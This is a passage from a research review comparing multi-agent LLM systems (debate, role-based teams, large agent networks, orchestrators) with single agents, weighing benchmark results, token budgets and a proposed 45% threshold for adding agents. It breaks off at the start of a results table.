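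Accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on common-sense questions. Many of the changes were small, and for three copies of GPT-4o-mini they were under one percentage point on every test, close to the zero average change expected under a martingale. Weaker groups lost more accuracy. On exam questions, a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40% to 28%, and a group of three Mistral agents fell from 33.6% to 24.4%, about the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

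When agents changed their answers, they went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. They were most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other agent shared it. This looks like giving in to peer pressure, as Wynn and colleagues interpret it, but an agent that knows nothing about its peers has some reason to doubt an answer that nobody else gave. That doubt should lead it to examine the arguments more closely, but these agents seldom benefited from doing so.

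The researchers also told the agents that they would earn a payoff only for correct answers. Harmful changes did not become significantly rarer, and in many cases became more common. Du and colleagues had more success with prompts that made agents "stubborn" about their own solutions, which led to longer debates and better final answers. Together with the agreement settings of Smit and colleagues, this suggests that the right amount of stubbornness depends on the model and the question.

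### How supporters reply

Some supporters accept these findings and blame the rules of the debate. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, argue that the usual rules reward the wrong behaviour: agents that must defend opposing positions send misleading messages to win, and agents that must reach consensus drop informative disagreements too early. They instead treat debate as a game in which both sides gain from informative and truthful messages. With pairs of different models, this approach consistently did better than earlier kinds of debate at tasks such as finding errors. That is a weaker result than beating a vote, but error detection is a sensible place to look for a benefit, because one good objection can be more useful than several repeated verdicts.

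*iMAD* (2025) proposes holding fewer debates. It reports that most debate systems use three to five times as many tokens as a single agent, often on questions that the single agent has already answered correctly. In its method, one agent answers first, and a debate starts only if that answer shows signs that a debate would help. This limits both token use and the chance that a debate will replace a correct answer with a wrong one, but it depends on predicting which answers are wrong.

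Defenders of peer systems can also reply that critics have mostly tested one design. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a review of 141 studies, finds that researchers have settled by convention on debates in which every agent reads every other agent's full text, the pattern of links never changes and a vote decides the result. They have not systematically compared the alternatives. The negative results therefore apply to that design more than to peer systems in general.

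Voting also works only when software can match and count the answers, a limit that doesn't show up in question-answering tests. Discussion would be most useful for open-ended work such as reports, but there is less evidence about that kind of work. When Choi and colleagues had agents debate summaries of news articles, the best summary's score hardly changed from round to round. Web search is more promising, as Kim and colleagues found that a peer team did 9.2% better at it than a single agent. Peers searching the web can share what they find on pages the others have not read, whereas debaters all start with the same question and the same knowledge.

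### Teams with fixed roles

Role-based teams try to create such differences by giving each agent its own job. *ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) simulates a software company that turns a short request, such as one for a board game, into a program. The work passes through design, coding and testing, which are split into five smaller tasks. Two agents handle each task by conversation. One agent, such as a reviewer, gives instructions, and the other, such as a programmer, carries them out. The second agent can first ask for details, such as the exact name of a missing software package.

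The conversation ends when the agents agree, when two successive revisions leave the code unchanged, or after ten rounds. Only the resulting solution, not the conversation, goes on to the next phase. This keeps every agent's context small, but later agents do not receive the reasons for earlier choices.

With GPT-3.5, 88% of the programs written by the role-based team ChatDev ran, compared with 36% of those from GPT-Engineer, a single agent that works in one step. ChatDev also used about 23,000 tokens per program, compared with 7,000 for GPT-Engineer, and took more than nine times as long. ChatDev could run and repair its code, but a single agent with the same budget could have done that too. The comparison therefore supports checking code, whether one agent does it or several.

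Qian and colleagues also deleted the role descriptions from the agents' instructions, and the share of programs that ran fell to 58%. They take this as evidence for the value of roles. They explain that a programmer agent told to prefer graphical interfaces builds one, while a programmer agent without that instruction writes a program that accepts only typed commands. This explanation supports a weaker claim, since a single agent could follow the same instruction.

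Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *MetaGPT*, put less trust in conversation, which they compare to the children's game in which a whispered message changes as it goes round. Their agents communicate through standard documents:

- A product manager turns the user's request into a list of requirements.
- An architect turns the requirements into a design that lists the files, data structures and interfaces.
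- A project manager assigns the programming tasks.
- An engineer writes the code, runs it, and makes up to three attempts to repair it.
- A quality-assurance engineer writes tests.

All the documents go into a shared pool. Each agent subscribes to the kinds relevant to its role and starts work once it has everything it needs. The architect, for instance, follows the requirements and can ignore the test reports. With GPT-4, MetaGPT solved 85.9% and 87.7% of the problems on two benchmarks of short programming tasks, the best results at the time. Running the code and repairing it accounted for 5.4 percentage points on the second benchmark, and this step relied on feedback from execution rather than from another agent.

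It is hard to tell from these two projects whether documents work better than conversation, because each team of agents did best in its own developers' experiments. In Qian and colleagues' tests, 41% of MetaGPT's programs worked, less than half of ChatDev's share.

Neither project is a good test of peers, either. Although no lead agent directs the work during a run, and any MetaGPT agent can read any document in the pool, the developers decided beforehand who does what and in which order. In ChatDev, one agent in each pair instructs the other, and a tester can send code back to the programmer but cannot reopen the design. Hong and colleagues call MetaGPT an assembly line, which also describes ChatDev. The results support dividing familiar work into a fixed sequence of steps, which a developer must know in advance.

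### Networks of a thousand agents

*Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024) extends the ChatDev approach to much larger groups. Its system, MacNet, is a network in which each point is an agent that produces a version of the work. Each link has a critic agent, which reads one version and tells the next agent how to improve it. The work moves only forwards, and agents pass on the latest version without the discussion behind it. As a result, the amount that the busiest agent must read grows in proportion to the number of points, n. It would grow with n² if agents passed on the full record.

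The researchers compared six topologies: a chain, a star, a tree, a set of layers, a mesh that links every pair of points, and a random network made by removing links from the mesh. They increased the number of points from 1 to 64. The phrase "over a thousand agents" in the paper's summary refers to the largest mesh, which has 64 points and 64 × 63/2 = 2,016 links, so nearly all its agents are critics. A chain with 64 points has only 127 agents.

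Quality rose slowly at first, then quickly, and then levelled off, in most topologies at around a hundred agents. The researchers describe this with a logistic curve:

quality = γ / (1 + e^(−β(log n − α))) + δ

Here δ is the starting level, γ the total possible gain, α the point at which quality rises fastest and β the steepness of the rise. They recommend about 16 points as a reasonable size. Random networks did best on average and took about half as long to run as meshes, perhaps because a few shortcuts spread the work without overloading any one agent.

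The evidence for a general law is thin. Each topology's curve has four constants fitted to results for seven network sizes, and an S-shaped curve with that many constants can fit many sets of seven points. The quality score is an average over four quite different tasks: answering exam questions, writing short functions, building small software projects, and writing sentences that include certain words. All the experiments used GPT-3.5.

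The average also hides failures. On the programming functions, a single agent reasoning step by step solved 61%, while small networks solved between 37% and 55%, depending on which of the six topologies they used. On exam questions, the random network scored 69% and the single agent 35%. But Du and colleagues got 64% from a single GPT-3.5 agent on a sample from the same test, so part of the gain may come from a weak baseline. Networks with 16 points also wrote outputs 7.5 times as long as a single agent's, and longer outputs score higher on some of the measures.

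In later work, Kim and colleagues doubt that the curve applies elsewhere, writing that the proposed law shows no significant universal pattern. More broadly, they object to judging teams by questions that need no interaction with an outside environment. Extra agents can outvote a mistake on such questions. But when agents act on websites or files, each step builds on the last, so a mistake can carry through the rest of the work.

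MacNet's agents also had no training in working together, and its designers chose the links between them. *Avalon-M1* (2026) trains groups of agents with rewards for their collective results. The groups settled on an arrangement that earlier network studies had not used, in which private messages pass mostly through a central agent while the agents pay close attention to one another's public messages. As these groups grow, their public communication increases faster than the number of agents, while their code output increases more slowly.

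## The case for a single agent

Engineers who favour a single agent argue that every message between agents loses information, and that multi-agent systems often do better only because they use more computation. They would give one agent the whole task and all the available computation, and add others only after measuring where it falls short.

### Cognition's argument

The best-known version of this argument is "Don't Build Multi-Agents" (June 2025) by Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin. The blogger jxnl (2025) retells Yan's main example in *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems*. The task is to build a clone of Flappy Bird, a game in which the player steers a bird between pipes. An orchestrator asks one worker for a moving background with pipes and another for a bird that goes up and down. The first produces scenery in the style of Super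 Mario Bros., the second draws a bird that neither matches the scenery nor moves like the one in the real game, and the orchestrator has to combine them.

Yan starts from the fact that a worker has only the context it receives. Copying the original request to both workers may not be enough, because in a real product the request usually follows a long conversation, and the lead agent has already read files and made choices before it divides the work. Any of those details may affect what a part should look like. Yan's first principle, as *Cognition / Devin* summarizes it, is therefore to share an agent's full trace, meaning everything it has read and done.

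Even a full trace is not enough, because the workers still cannot see each other's work in progress. Antonelli (2025), in *Context Engineering*, quotes Yan's second principle, that actions carry implicit decisions and conflicting decisions lead to bad results. For example, writing code to draw a bird also means choosing a visual style, even if no one has discussed it.

People handle this by talking to each other as they work. Yan doubted that agents in 2025 could collaborate this way much more reliably than a single agent could do the whole job (quoted in the forum post *evaluating the hype insights on multi agent system*). The default should therefore be one agent working in a continuous thread, where each action can take all earlier ones into account. If the history outgrows the context window, a separate model compresses it, as Biweekly Engineering's *The Case Against Multi-Agents* explains.

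Kellogg (2025) objects in *The Case Against Multi-Agents* that this compressing model is itself a second agent. The objection has some force, since a compressed history can omit company B's June year-end as easily as a worker's report can. But no other agent is making decisions while the history is compressed, so the compressor can lose information without producing two halves that do not fit. Yan's argument is therefore stronger against agents that make changes in parallel than against summaries in general. It also applies less to research, because two reports with different assumptions are usually easier to reconcile than two halves of a program.

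Yan has since narrowed the claim. In April 2026, Cognition (2026) announced a follow-up titled "Multi-Agents: What's Actually Working". According to the summary on Cognition's blog, a narrower class of systems now works, in which several agents contribute intelligence but "writes stay single-threaded". ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) lists three such designs:

- A separate agent reviews the code that another has written.
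- A small, fast model does the work and consults a larger, more expensive one on hard points.
- A manager divides a large task among several other agents.

The last design comes close to what Yan had warned against. Cognition runs each managed Devin in its own virtual machine, which stops the workers from overwriting one another's files but not from making incompatible assumptions.

### Why a summary cannot add information

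Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, put the argument about lost information in mathematical form. Let Y be the correct answer, C the full context and M a message that an agent writes from C. The mutual information I(Y; C) measures how much knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y. The data processing inequality, a standard theorem, states that

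I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Suppose the question is whether company B's growth figure covers the calendar year. If both answers seem equally likely beforehand, the answer Y has one bit of uncertainty. B's filings C settle the question, so I(Y; C) = 1. If a worker's summary M gives only the growth rate, which doesn't indicate the reporting period, then I(Y; M) = 0. A summary that also states that the reporting year ends in June carries the full bit, which is the most any summary can carry.

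The same reasoning applies to errors. An agent with the full context C could always write the message M itself and answer from the message alone, so Pₑ(C) ≤ Pₑ(M), where Pₑ is the lowest error rate an ideal reader could achieve.

This result leaves the question open because language models are not ideal readers. Tran and Kiela write C̃ for the context that an agent can effectively use. Both C̃ and M can contain less information about the answer than C does, and the theorem does not establish which of the two contains more. An agent with 180,000 tokens of filings in its window may overlook the line about June. A worker that reads only B's filings may catch that line and report it, which would make its summary more useful to the agent than the filings themselves.

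The inequality also does not account for the computation needed to work something out. A 600-digit number determines its prime factors, so a message stating the factors adds no information in this sense, but it is still useful to anyone who needs them. The inequality applies only if the worker wrote its message from material the single agent already has. A worker that searches the web brings in pages the single agent has not read, although a single agent with enough time and context could read them too.

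### Teams and single agents on equal budgets

Tran and Kiela tested how much this matters in practice by giving single agents and teams the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses for intermediate reasoning before it answers. They used two sets of multi-hop questions, which require several facts in sequence, such as where the founder of the company that made a certain film was born. The agents had no tools and answered from what the models had learned in training.

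The single agent received the whole budget, while each team divided it among its agents. In the sequential team, a planner split the question into steps and each worker passed its result to the next. In another team, workers solved separate parts in parallel. The other three teams gave every worker the full question. One assigned roles such as solver and skeptic, another held a debate between two agents, and the third was an ensemble whose judge picked one of several independent answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over four models and both sets of questions.

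| Thinking tokens allowed | One agent | Sequential | Parallel parts | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

Tran and Kiela set aside the results for 100 tokens, which they consider too few for useful reasoning. At every larger budget, the single agent had the highest average. At 10,000 tokens, it led the three teams whose workers all received the full question by less than a point, and the two teams that divided the question by about three and four points. We would expect this pattern if dividing the question loses information but dividing a large token budget does little harm.

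The matching was imperfect, mostly in ways that favoured the teams. Tran and Kiela capped the token budget but did not require systems to use all of it. With a cap of 1,000 tokens, the sequential team using Gemini 2.5 Flash produced about twice as much visible thinking as the single agent and still scored lower. Prompts did not count towards the budget, so agents in a team could read one another's messages without using any of it.

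Debate beat the single agent at every budget in one case, when the strongest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered the harder questions. At 10,000 tokens, debate scored 45.8% and the single agent 42.8%. A prompt that made the single agent consider several interpretations before answering raised its score to 43.6%. Tran and Kiela count systems as tied if their 95% confidence intervals overlap, and by that test a single agent was best or tied for best at every budget above 100 tokens. The test is lenient, because intervals can overlap even when there is a real difference.

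The two approaches also failed on different questions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1,000 tokens, only the single agent was right on 124 of 1,175 questions, and only the sequential team was right on 72. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other entities. This sometimes turned up an answer that the single agent had missed, but often led the team away from the question. On 23 of the 124 questions that only the single agent got right, the correct answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final answer.

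Tran and Kiela also damaged the context to test the exception that the theory allows. When they replaced 70% of the tokens with random words or blanks, the sequential team did better than the single agent. The single agent stayed ahead when they replaced 30%, and also when they added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, which resemble the clutter in a real context window much more than random words do. So the exception exists, but this experiment gives little reason to think that ordinary clutter is enough to trigger it. The contexts were short, however, and a window with hundreds of thousands of tokens may behave differently.

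### Stronger models gain less from teams

*Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a newer model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to repeat earlier comparisons of single agents and teams. Its older figures come from the papers that introduced each team. Each cell in the middle columns gives the single agent's score, then the team's, in percent.

| Team and test | Older model | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Share of errors removed, older → newer |
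|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, short programs (HumanEval) | 67.0 → 87.7 | 90.2 → 93.2 | 63% → 31% |
| Self-collaboration, short programs (MBPP) | 52.2 → 68.2 | 79.6 → 80.8 | 33% → 6% |
| Debate, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 77 → 85 | 93.8 → 94.6 | 35% → 13% |

A smaller gain is partly inevitable, because a single agent that scores 94% leaves a team little to improve. The last column therefore counts only the errors that remained, and the teams' contribution shrank by that measure too. Kim and colleagues later estimated that adding agents tends to stop helping once a single agent scores about 45%. But these are short tasks, and Gao and colleagues found that teams still did consistently better on AIME, a hard mathematics competition.

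The team and the single agent did not have equal token budgets. On AIME, the team read 220 times as many tokens as the single agent and wrote 11 times as many. Across nine sets of tasks, teams wrote between 2 and 22 times as many tokens as single agents. The AIME result therefore shows that a team can use much more computation to get more answers right, but a single agent given the same budget might also have improved.

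Gao and colleagues also give an example of information lost in a hand-off. In one mathematics problem, a solver reached the correct answer, 55, but a summarizer reported only that the three solvers disagreed. In the next round, the same solver no longer had its earlier solution, concluded that it had misread the problem, and answered 28. Extra information can also do harm. In a programming team, the analyst and the tester raised so many unnecessary special cases that the programmer failed at the task itself.

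One proposal is to use both approaches, for example by starting with a single agent and passing a request on to a team only when needed. This improved accuracy by 1.1 to 12%, depending on the application. Teams and single agents were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of the examples, so most requests gain no accuracy from a team.

### Anthropic's advice to remove workers

Anthropic, which had promoted teams of agents, now advises many business customers to use fewer. In September 2026 it published a design for shopping assistants in which one agent handles the whole conversation. A Chinese press report, 智东西's *Anthropic“开源”电商Agent* (2026), explains that the cart, the budget and the customer's preferences all belong to one conversation, and that handing them from agent to agent uses tokens, takes time and loses context.

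Anthropic's *Building agents* (October 2026) extends the advice to other companies. In it, Diane Sarkis describes businesses that give each department its own subagent, so the system copies the organization chart. She recommends folding many of these subagents into the main agent and turning their instructions into "skills". The main agent sees a short description of each skill and loads the full text only when needed. It can look up tools the same way, which Anthropic earlier reported cuts token use by up to 85%. This weakens one argument for specialized workers, that a single agent cannot handle so many tools and instructions.

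Anthropic reports that in comparisons across several companies, a single agent with skills frequently produced better results than a team of agents or one agent with a very long prompt, often at lower cost and with less delay. One company ran its customer service on a dozen specialist subagents, which made the service slow and its tone hard to keep consistent. Another found that a single agent ran about twice as fast as its team of agents, according to the Japanese edition, Anthropic's *エージェントの構築* (2026). The edition also credits better models, which it says have been able to do far more than most teams expected since Claude Opus 4.5.

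This evidence is suggestive but thin. Anthropic names none of these customers and gives no scores, and it looked at companies that had benefited from the change. It claims that retailers' shopping carts grew by up to 35% with the shopping assistant, but this is not a comparison of one agent with several. However, Anthropic charges developers by the token, so it has no obvious short-term interest in telling them to use fewer. *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (Cornelißen, 2026) also cites an October test by the evaluation company Vals AI, in which teams of agents cost much more and performed hardly any better.

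Removing workers can also introduce errors. Cornelißen describes a customer-support system that became faster after its workers were merged into the main agent, but the main agent began answering a question about delivery dates without looking up the shipment. Anthropic therefore tells developers to collect about ten test tasks with known good results before changing anything, then merge one worker at a time. They should run each task more than once, because in one example a new fault appeared in only one of two runs.

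Anthropic still recommends workers for parallel tasks and for cases where a single agent measurably struggles with a full context window, too many tools or conflicting instructions.

### What a matched token budget leaves out

Supporters of teams reply that some tasks do not fit into one context window, and that workers keep clutter out of the main agent's window even when a task does fit. Tran and Kiela's questions were too short to test these claims, but their method of matching token budgets could also be used on longer tasks. A test on longer tasks should let the single agent clear or compress its history, since clearing it gave the single Kimi K2.5 agent most of the swarm's gain on one benchmark.

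A token budget does not measure waiting time. Ten agents that use 10,000 tokens each count the same as one agent that uses 100,000, even if they finish in a tenth of the time. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* predicts that the benefits of working in parallel will become too large to ignore as tasks get longer. The Anthropic customer whose single agent was twice as fast as its team of agents does not refute this, because those agents may have worked one at a time.

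A token budget also doesn't account for price. In an October 2025 statement quoted by Willison, Claude Code's product manager said that it uses a small model, Haiku 4.5, for the worker that explores a programmer's files. If a small model's tokens cost a fifth as much, a team of small workers can use three times as many tokens as a single large agent and still cost 40% less. Cognition reports that SWE-check, a small model it trained to find bugs, matches the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 on Cognition's internal tests and runs about ten times as fast. But Yan's original post discusses earlier systems in which a large model described a change to a program and a small model often made it incorrectly because the instructions were slightly ambiguous.

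The remaining reply concerns review, and it can also be tested with a matched budget. An agent that has written a program has its own reasoning in its context window, including any mistaken assumption, and may repeat the mistake when it checks the work. A reviewer that has only the finished program does not start from that assumption, so having less information helps here. Cognition's reviewer works this way and finds an average of two bugs in each proposed set of changes, about 58% of them severe, according to gu-log's report on Yan's follow-up. To show that a second agent is necessary, Cognition would also have to give the original agent the same number of tokens to review its own code, once with its history and once after clearing it.

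## Which structure wins on which task

Supporters of lead agents, peers and single agents have mostly tested their own designs on tasks they chose themselves. Kim and colleagues at Google and MIT ran all five architectures on the same tasks, with the same models, tools and task instructions. They published a first version of the study in December 2025 and have since added more data, which makes several of the original conclusions look weaker.

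### Six benchmarks and five architectures

The first version used the first four of these benchmarks, and the enlarged version adds the last two:

- Finance Agent has 50 questions of the kind a junior analyst answers, such as what explains a company's earnings.
- BrowseComp-Plus has 100 questions that require information from several websites.
- Workbench has 100 office jobs, such as managing a calendar or customer records, and offers 16 tools.
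- PlanCraft has 100 tasks in which an agent makes an item in the game Minecraft from the materials it has.
- SWE-bench Verified consists of real faults in published software, which an agent must repair so that the program passes its tests. Kim and colleagues used 20 of them.
- Terminal-Bench consists of command-line jobs, such as configuring a network or training a model. They used 20 of these too.

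The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and ranged from Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 3.7 to GPT-5. Nine models in five architectures make 45 configurations per benchmark. Anthropic withdrew Sonnet 3.7 before the last two benchmarks were added, which left 40 configurations for each of those and 260 in total, compared with 180 in the first version. (The detailed results for the last two also cover Gemini 3 Flash, which the total leaves out.)

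A single agent could take up to 10 steps per task. The orchestrator had three workers and up to five rounds, with three steps per worker in each round. Three peers debated for three rounds, also with three steps each per round. The independent team had three agents. The hybrid used the orchestrator design but allowed some messages between workers. Kim and colleagues did not tune the prompts for any model or architecture, which keeps the comparison even but may understate what a carefully built team can do.

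### Results by task

The table gives the single agent's average score and each team's relative change from it. On Finance Agent, for example, the orchestrator's team raised the score from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%.

| Benchmark | One agent | Independent | Orchestrator | Peers | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% | +73.1% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% | small gain |
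| Workbench | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% | −1.2% |
| PlanCraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% | −39.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 52.2% | −15% | −3% | −5% | −2% |
| Terminal-Bench | 34.4% | +2% | −19% | −6% | −15% |

The average change over all teams and benchmarks is −0.3%, but this figure describes no actual task well because it combines large gains with large losses. The orchestrator's team gained 28.2 percentage points on finance and lost 28.6 on crafting.

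Results differ much more clearly between tasks than between orchestrators and peers. The orchestrator's team scored 2.2 points higher than the peers on finance and 2.8 points lower on web browsing. With 50 or 100 questions per model, gaps of this size could easily be due to chance. The table gives a good reason to avoid independent agents on most of these tasks, but their final step only joined the outputs, which is a poor way to answer a web question that has one correct answer.

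Kim and colleagues also report that the best architecture depends on which company's models are used, but the evidence for this is weak. They give the success rate of OpenAI's single agents on finance as 46.5% in one passage and 39% in another.

A smaller experiment on BrowseComp-Plus tested whether the stronger model should be the orchestrator or the workers. In all three model families, a weak orchestrator with strong workers beat a strong orchestrator with weak workers by two to five points, a small difference for 100 questions. All six mixed teams scored below a team using only the stronger model. Anthropic's Research feature used the opposite arrangement, with its larger model as the orchestrator.

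### Why finance gained and crafting lost

One PlanCraft task is to make a wall of diorite, a kind of stone. The recipe uses six blocks in a two-by-three pattern. The single agent looks up the recipe, moves the blocks into place and crafts the wall in three turns, each of which is one cycle of reasoning and acting.

The orchestrator assigns one worker to look up the recipe, a second to check the inventory and a third to craft the item. Any agent could have looked up the recipe instantly, and every agent can already see the inventory. Only the third worker does necessary work, and the team spends much of its effort on messages about the first two tasks.

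Kim and colleagues conclude that tasks with strictly ordered steps do not suit teams. Bad delegation may account for part of the loss, since a sensible lead would have kept a three-step job for itself. But it doesn't explain why the peers lost 41.5%, because they had no lead to divide the task badly.

In the finance example, a single agent researching a merger searches the web for news and finds only superficial coverage. It then does a shallow search of EDGAR, the US regulator's database of company filings. It spends turns three to seven pursuing leads one at a time, and still covers too little. An orchestrator can assign the regulatory side to one worker while others search elsewhere. In a January 2026 summary, Kim and colleagues list revenue trends, cost structures and market comparisons as parts of a financial question that agents can study in parallel.

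They also tried to measure whether the agents' messages were useful. Before and after the agents coordinated, they sampled ten lines of reasoning and estimated how uncertain the outcome was:

information gain = ½ log₂ (variance before / variance after)

If the estimated chance of success is p, the variance is p(1 − p). A rise from 50% to 90% cuts the variance from 0.25 to 0.09, a gain of about 0.7 bits. On finance, successful runs gained 1.4 bits on average and failed runs 0.4. On PlanCraft, information gain was not significantly related to the benefit from a team, which fits the crafting example, where the workers had nothing useful to tell one another. The measure is flawed because a team that becomes confident in a wrong answer also reduces its uncertainty.

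### What coordination costs

Kim and colleagues measure coordination overhead in turns:

overhead = (team turns − single-agent turns) / single-agent turns

The single agent averaged 7.2 turns per task and the orchestrator's team averaged 27.7, an overhead of (27.7 − 7.2) / 7.2 = 285%. Efficiency is the success rate divided by the number of turns relative to the single agent, which for the orchestrator's team is 0.463 / (27.7 / 7.2) = 0.120. The table shows averages for the original four benchmarks.

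| Architecture | Turns | Overhead | Success rate | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 7.2 | – | 46.6% | 0.466 |
| Independent | 11.4 | 58% | 37.0% | 0.234 |
| Peers | 26.1 | 263% | 47.7% | 0.132 |
| Orchestrator | 27.7 | 285% | 46.3% | 0.120 |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 515% | 45.2% | 0.074 |

The hybrid took 60% more turns than the orchestrator's team and did no better. On these tasks, the extra channels between workers bought nothing.

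These figures also cast doubt on the claim that the budgets matched. Kim and colleagues say they equalized the maximum number of steps, but under their settings the orchestrator's workers could take 3 × 3 × 5 = 45 steps and the peers 27, while the single agent had 10. The single agent's success per token was 3.1 times that of the orchestrator's team, and their success rates were almost the same, so the team must have used about three times as many tokens.

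The finance gain therefore does not show what an orchestrator adds with equal computation. A single agent given 30 or 40 steps might have made up much of the difference, but Kim and colleagues did not test this. The crafting loss is more convincing, because the teams did worse despite using more computation. Kim and colleagues attribute the loss to coordination leaving each agent too little budget for reasoning. But each peer took about nine turns on average, more than the single agent took for the whole task, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation.

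Some overhead comes from the software that runs the agents. In *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026) sent the question "What is 2+2?" through nine agent frameworks and through a direct call to the same model. The direct call took about half a second, and most frameworks took between half a second and 1.3 seconds. Concordia, a framework for social simulations in which a "game master" interprets every action, took 30.6 seconds. A minimal version that they built of the same design took half a second, so nearly all of Concordia's delay came from its implementation. Measuring overhead in turns leaves out such delays, but the result still depends on how a developer writes the coordination loop.

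### How turns grow with team size

Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to the number of turns T that a team of n agents takes:

T = 2.72 (n + 0.5)^1.724

An exponent above 1 means that the number of turns grows faster than the number of agents. Six agents would take about 69 turns and ten would take about 157, nearly 22 times as many as one agent. Kim and colleagues infer from this that a fixed budget sets a hard limit of three or four agents, beyond which each agent's reasoning gets much worse.

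The curve was fitted to teams of one to four agents that also differ in architecture. It predicts 5.5 turns for a single agent, which took 7.2. For three agents it predicts 23.6, but three independent agents took 11.4 and three peers took 26.1. Most of the rise from one agent to four reflects the switch from working alone to designs in which agents communicate more and more, so the exponent is weak evidence of how turns grow when a team adds members without changing its design.

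A separate test compared teams of three, five, seven and nine agents. Teams running Gemini 2.0 Flash improved up to seven agents and then declined. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, peer teams scored best with fewer than seven, and the orchestrator's team gained little beyond five. The limit therefore depended on the model, but for both it was above three or four agents.

Which structure wins may also depend on how much the agents read. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) describes a peer system whose agents publish findings to a shared store and cite the ones they build on, which helps other agents find the important messages. The system's performance kept improving up to 128 agents. The paper attributes the diminishing returns in earlier work, including that of Kim and colleagues, to designs that don't limit how much each agent reads.

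### The 45% threshold

The best-known rule from this research is that adding agents stops helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. Kim and colleagues derived the figure from a regression, a formula that predicts a system's score from the model's ability, the number of agents, the number of tools and other measurements. In simplified form, the part that concerns team size is

effect of more agents = 0.040 − 0.236 z

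Here z is the single agent's score, in standard deviations above or below the average. The effect is zero at z = 0.040 / 0.236 = 0.17, which Kim and colleagues convert to a success rate of about 45%. The formula predicts a gain below that point and a loss above it.

But single agents in this study also averaged about 45%. The first coefficient, 0.040, is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and if it were exactly zero, the threshold would equal that average. Researchers who found the same pattern on harder or easier tasks would therefore get a different threshold.

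The statistical support is also weaker than Kim and colleagues suggest. Their regression tests 19 effects at once, so a few may look significant by luck. And the 260 results come from only six benchmarks, which matters because all the results on one benchmark share features such as the number of tools. Kim and colleagues apply a separate correction for each problem:

| Effect on the score | Survives correction for 19 tests | Survives correction for six benchmarks |
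|---|---|---|
| Single-agent score | Yes | Yes |
| Single-agent score × number of agents | No | No |
| Number of tools | Yes | No |
| Efficiency × number of tools | Yes | No |
| Model capability | No | No |
| Error amplification × single-agent score | No | Yes |

The paper calls the saturation of gains its most robust finding and cites the first row as evidence. That row shows only that systems score higher on benchmarks where a single agent scores higher, which is expected. The threshold depends on the second row, which fails both corrections.

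Kim and colleagues tested the rule more directly on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, and report that it held in 94% of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. Below the threshold, the rule counted as holding if the best of the four teams beat the single agent. If all five systems were equally good, a team would still come first four times in five by luck, ignoring ties. Each score is based on 20 tasks, so one task is worth five points and the margin of error is about 20 points either way.

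The evidence is better above the 45% threshold. Comparing the single agent with the average of the four teams removes the advantage the teams get when only the best one is counted. In the full results, which include Gemini 3 Flash, the average team did worse than the single agent in all nine cases where the single agent scored 45% or more, and better in six of the nine cases below 45%. Some of this is still due to chance, since a single agent with a lucky run is more likely both to pass 45% and to beat the teams. But a high single-agent score still seems to be a good reason not to add agents. A low score doesn't mean that adding them will help. On Terminal-Bench, single agents averaged 34%, and three of the four team designs did worse.

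*PACE* (2026) adds that high and low baselines usually come from different benchmarks, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the baseline from that of the task. It also raises the familiar objections to such thresholds, that scores have a ceiling and that teams use extra computation.

*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) tested the rule on tasks in which an agent works with a customer played by another model. The rule predicts that teams gain when the single agent scores below 45%. Only two cases were clearly below that threshold, and teams gained nothing in either. In one case near the threshold, the team tied with the single agent, but it led by ten points when the researchers changed the model that played the customer. The researchers suggest that conversations suit teams badly because the customer reveals information turn by turn, so an orchestrator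 cannot divide the task in advance.

### Choosing an architecture in advance

Kim and colleagues also use the regression to choose the best architecture for a task. They report that its choice was right for 87% of the configurations left out of the fitting, compared with 20% for random choice. But those configurations came from benchmarks that were also used in the fitting. If peers win on Workbench with most models, it is fairly easy to predict that they will win there with one more model.

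Predicting the scores themselves is harder. In the first version, the formula explained 51.3% of the variance in held-out scores. With six benchmarks, that fell to 37.3%. A simpler formula that uses only the model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36.0%, so the measurements of overhead, messages, efficiency and errors together add 1.3 percentage points. Replacing the general capability score with each model's average single-agent score on these benchmarks raises the full formula's figure to 41.3%.

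Kim and colleagues deserve credit for publishing the weaker result. In the first version, they also claimed that the formula's predictions explained 89% of the variance on unseen types of task. In the enlarged version, they instead describe such predictions as a challenge.

Newer models offered another test. Kim and colleagues ran three models that had played no part in the fitting on BrowseComp-Plus, with these success rates in percent:

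| Model | One agent | Independent | Orchestrator | Peers | Hybrid |
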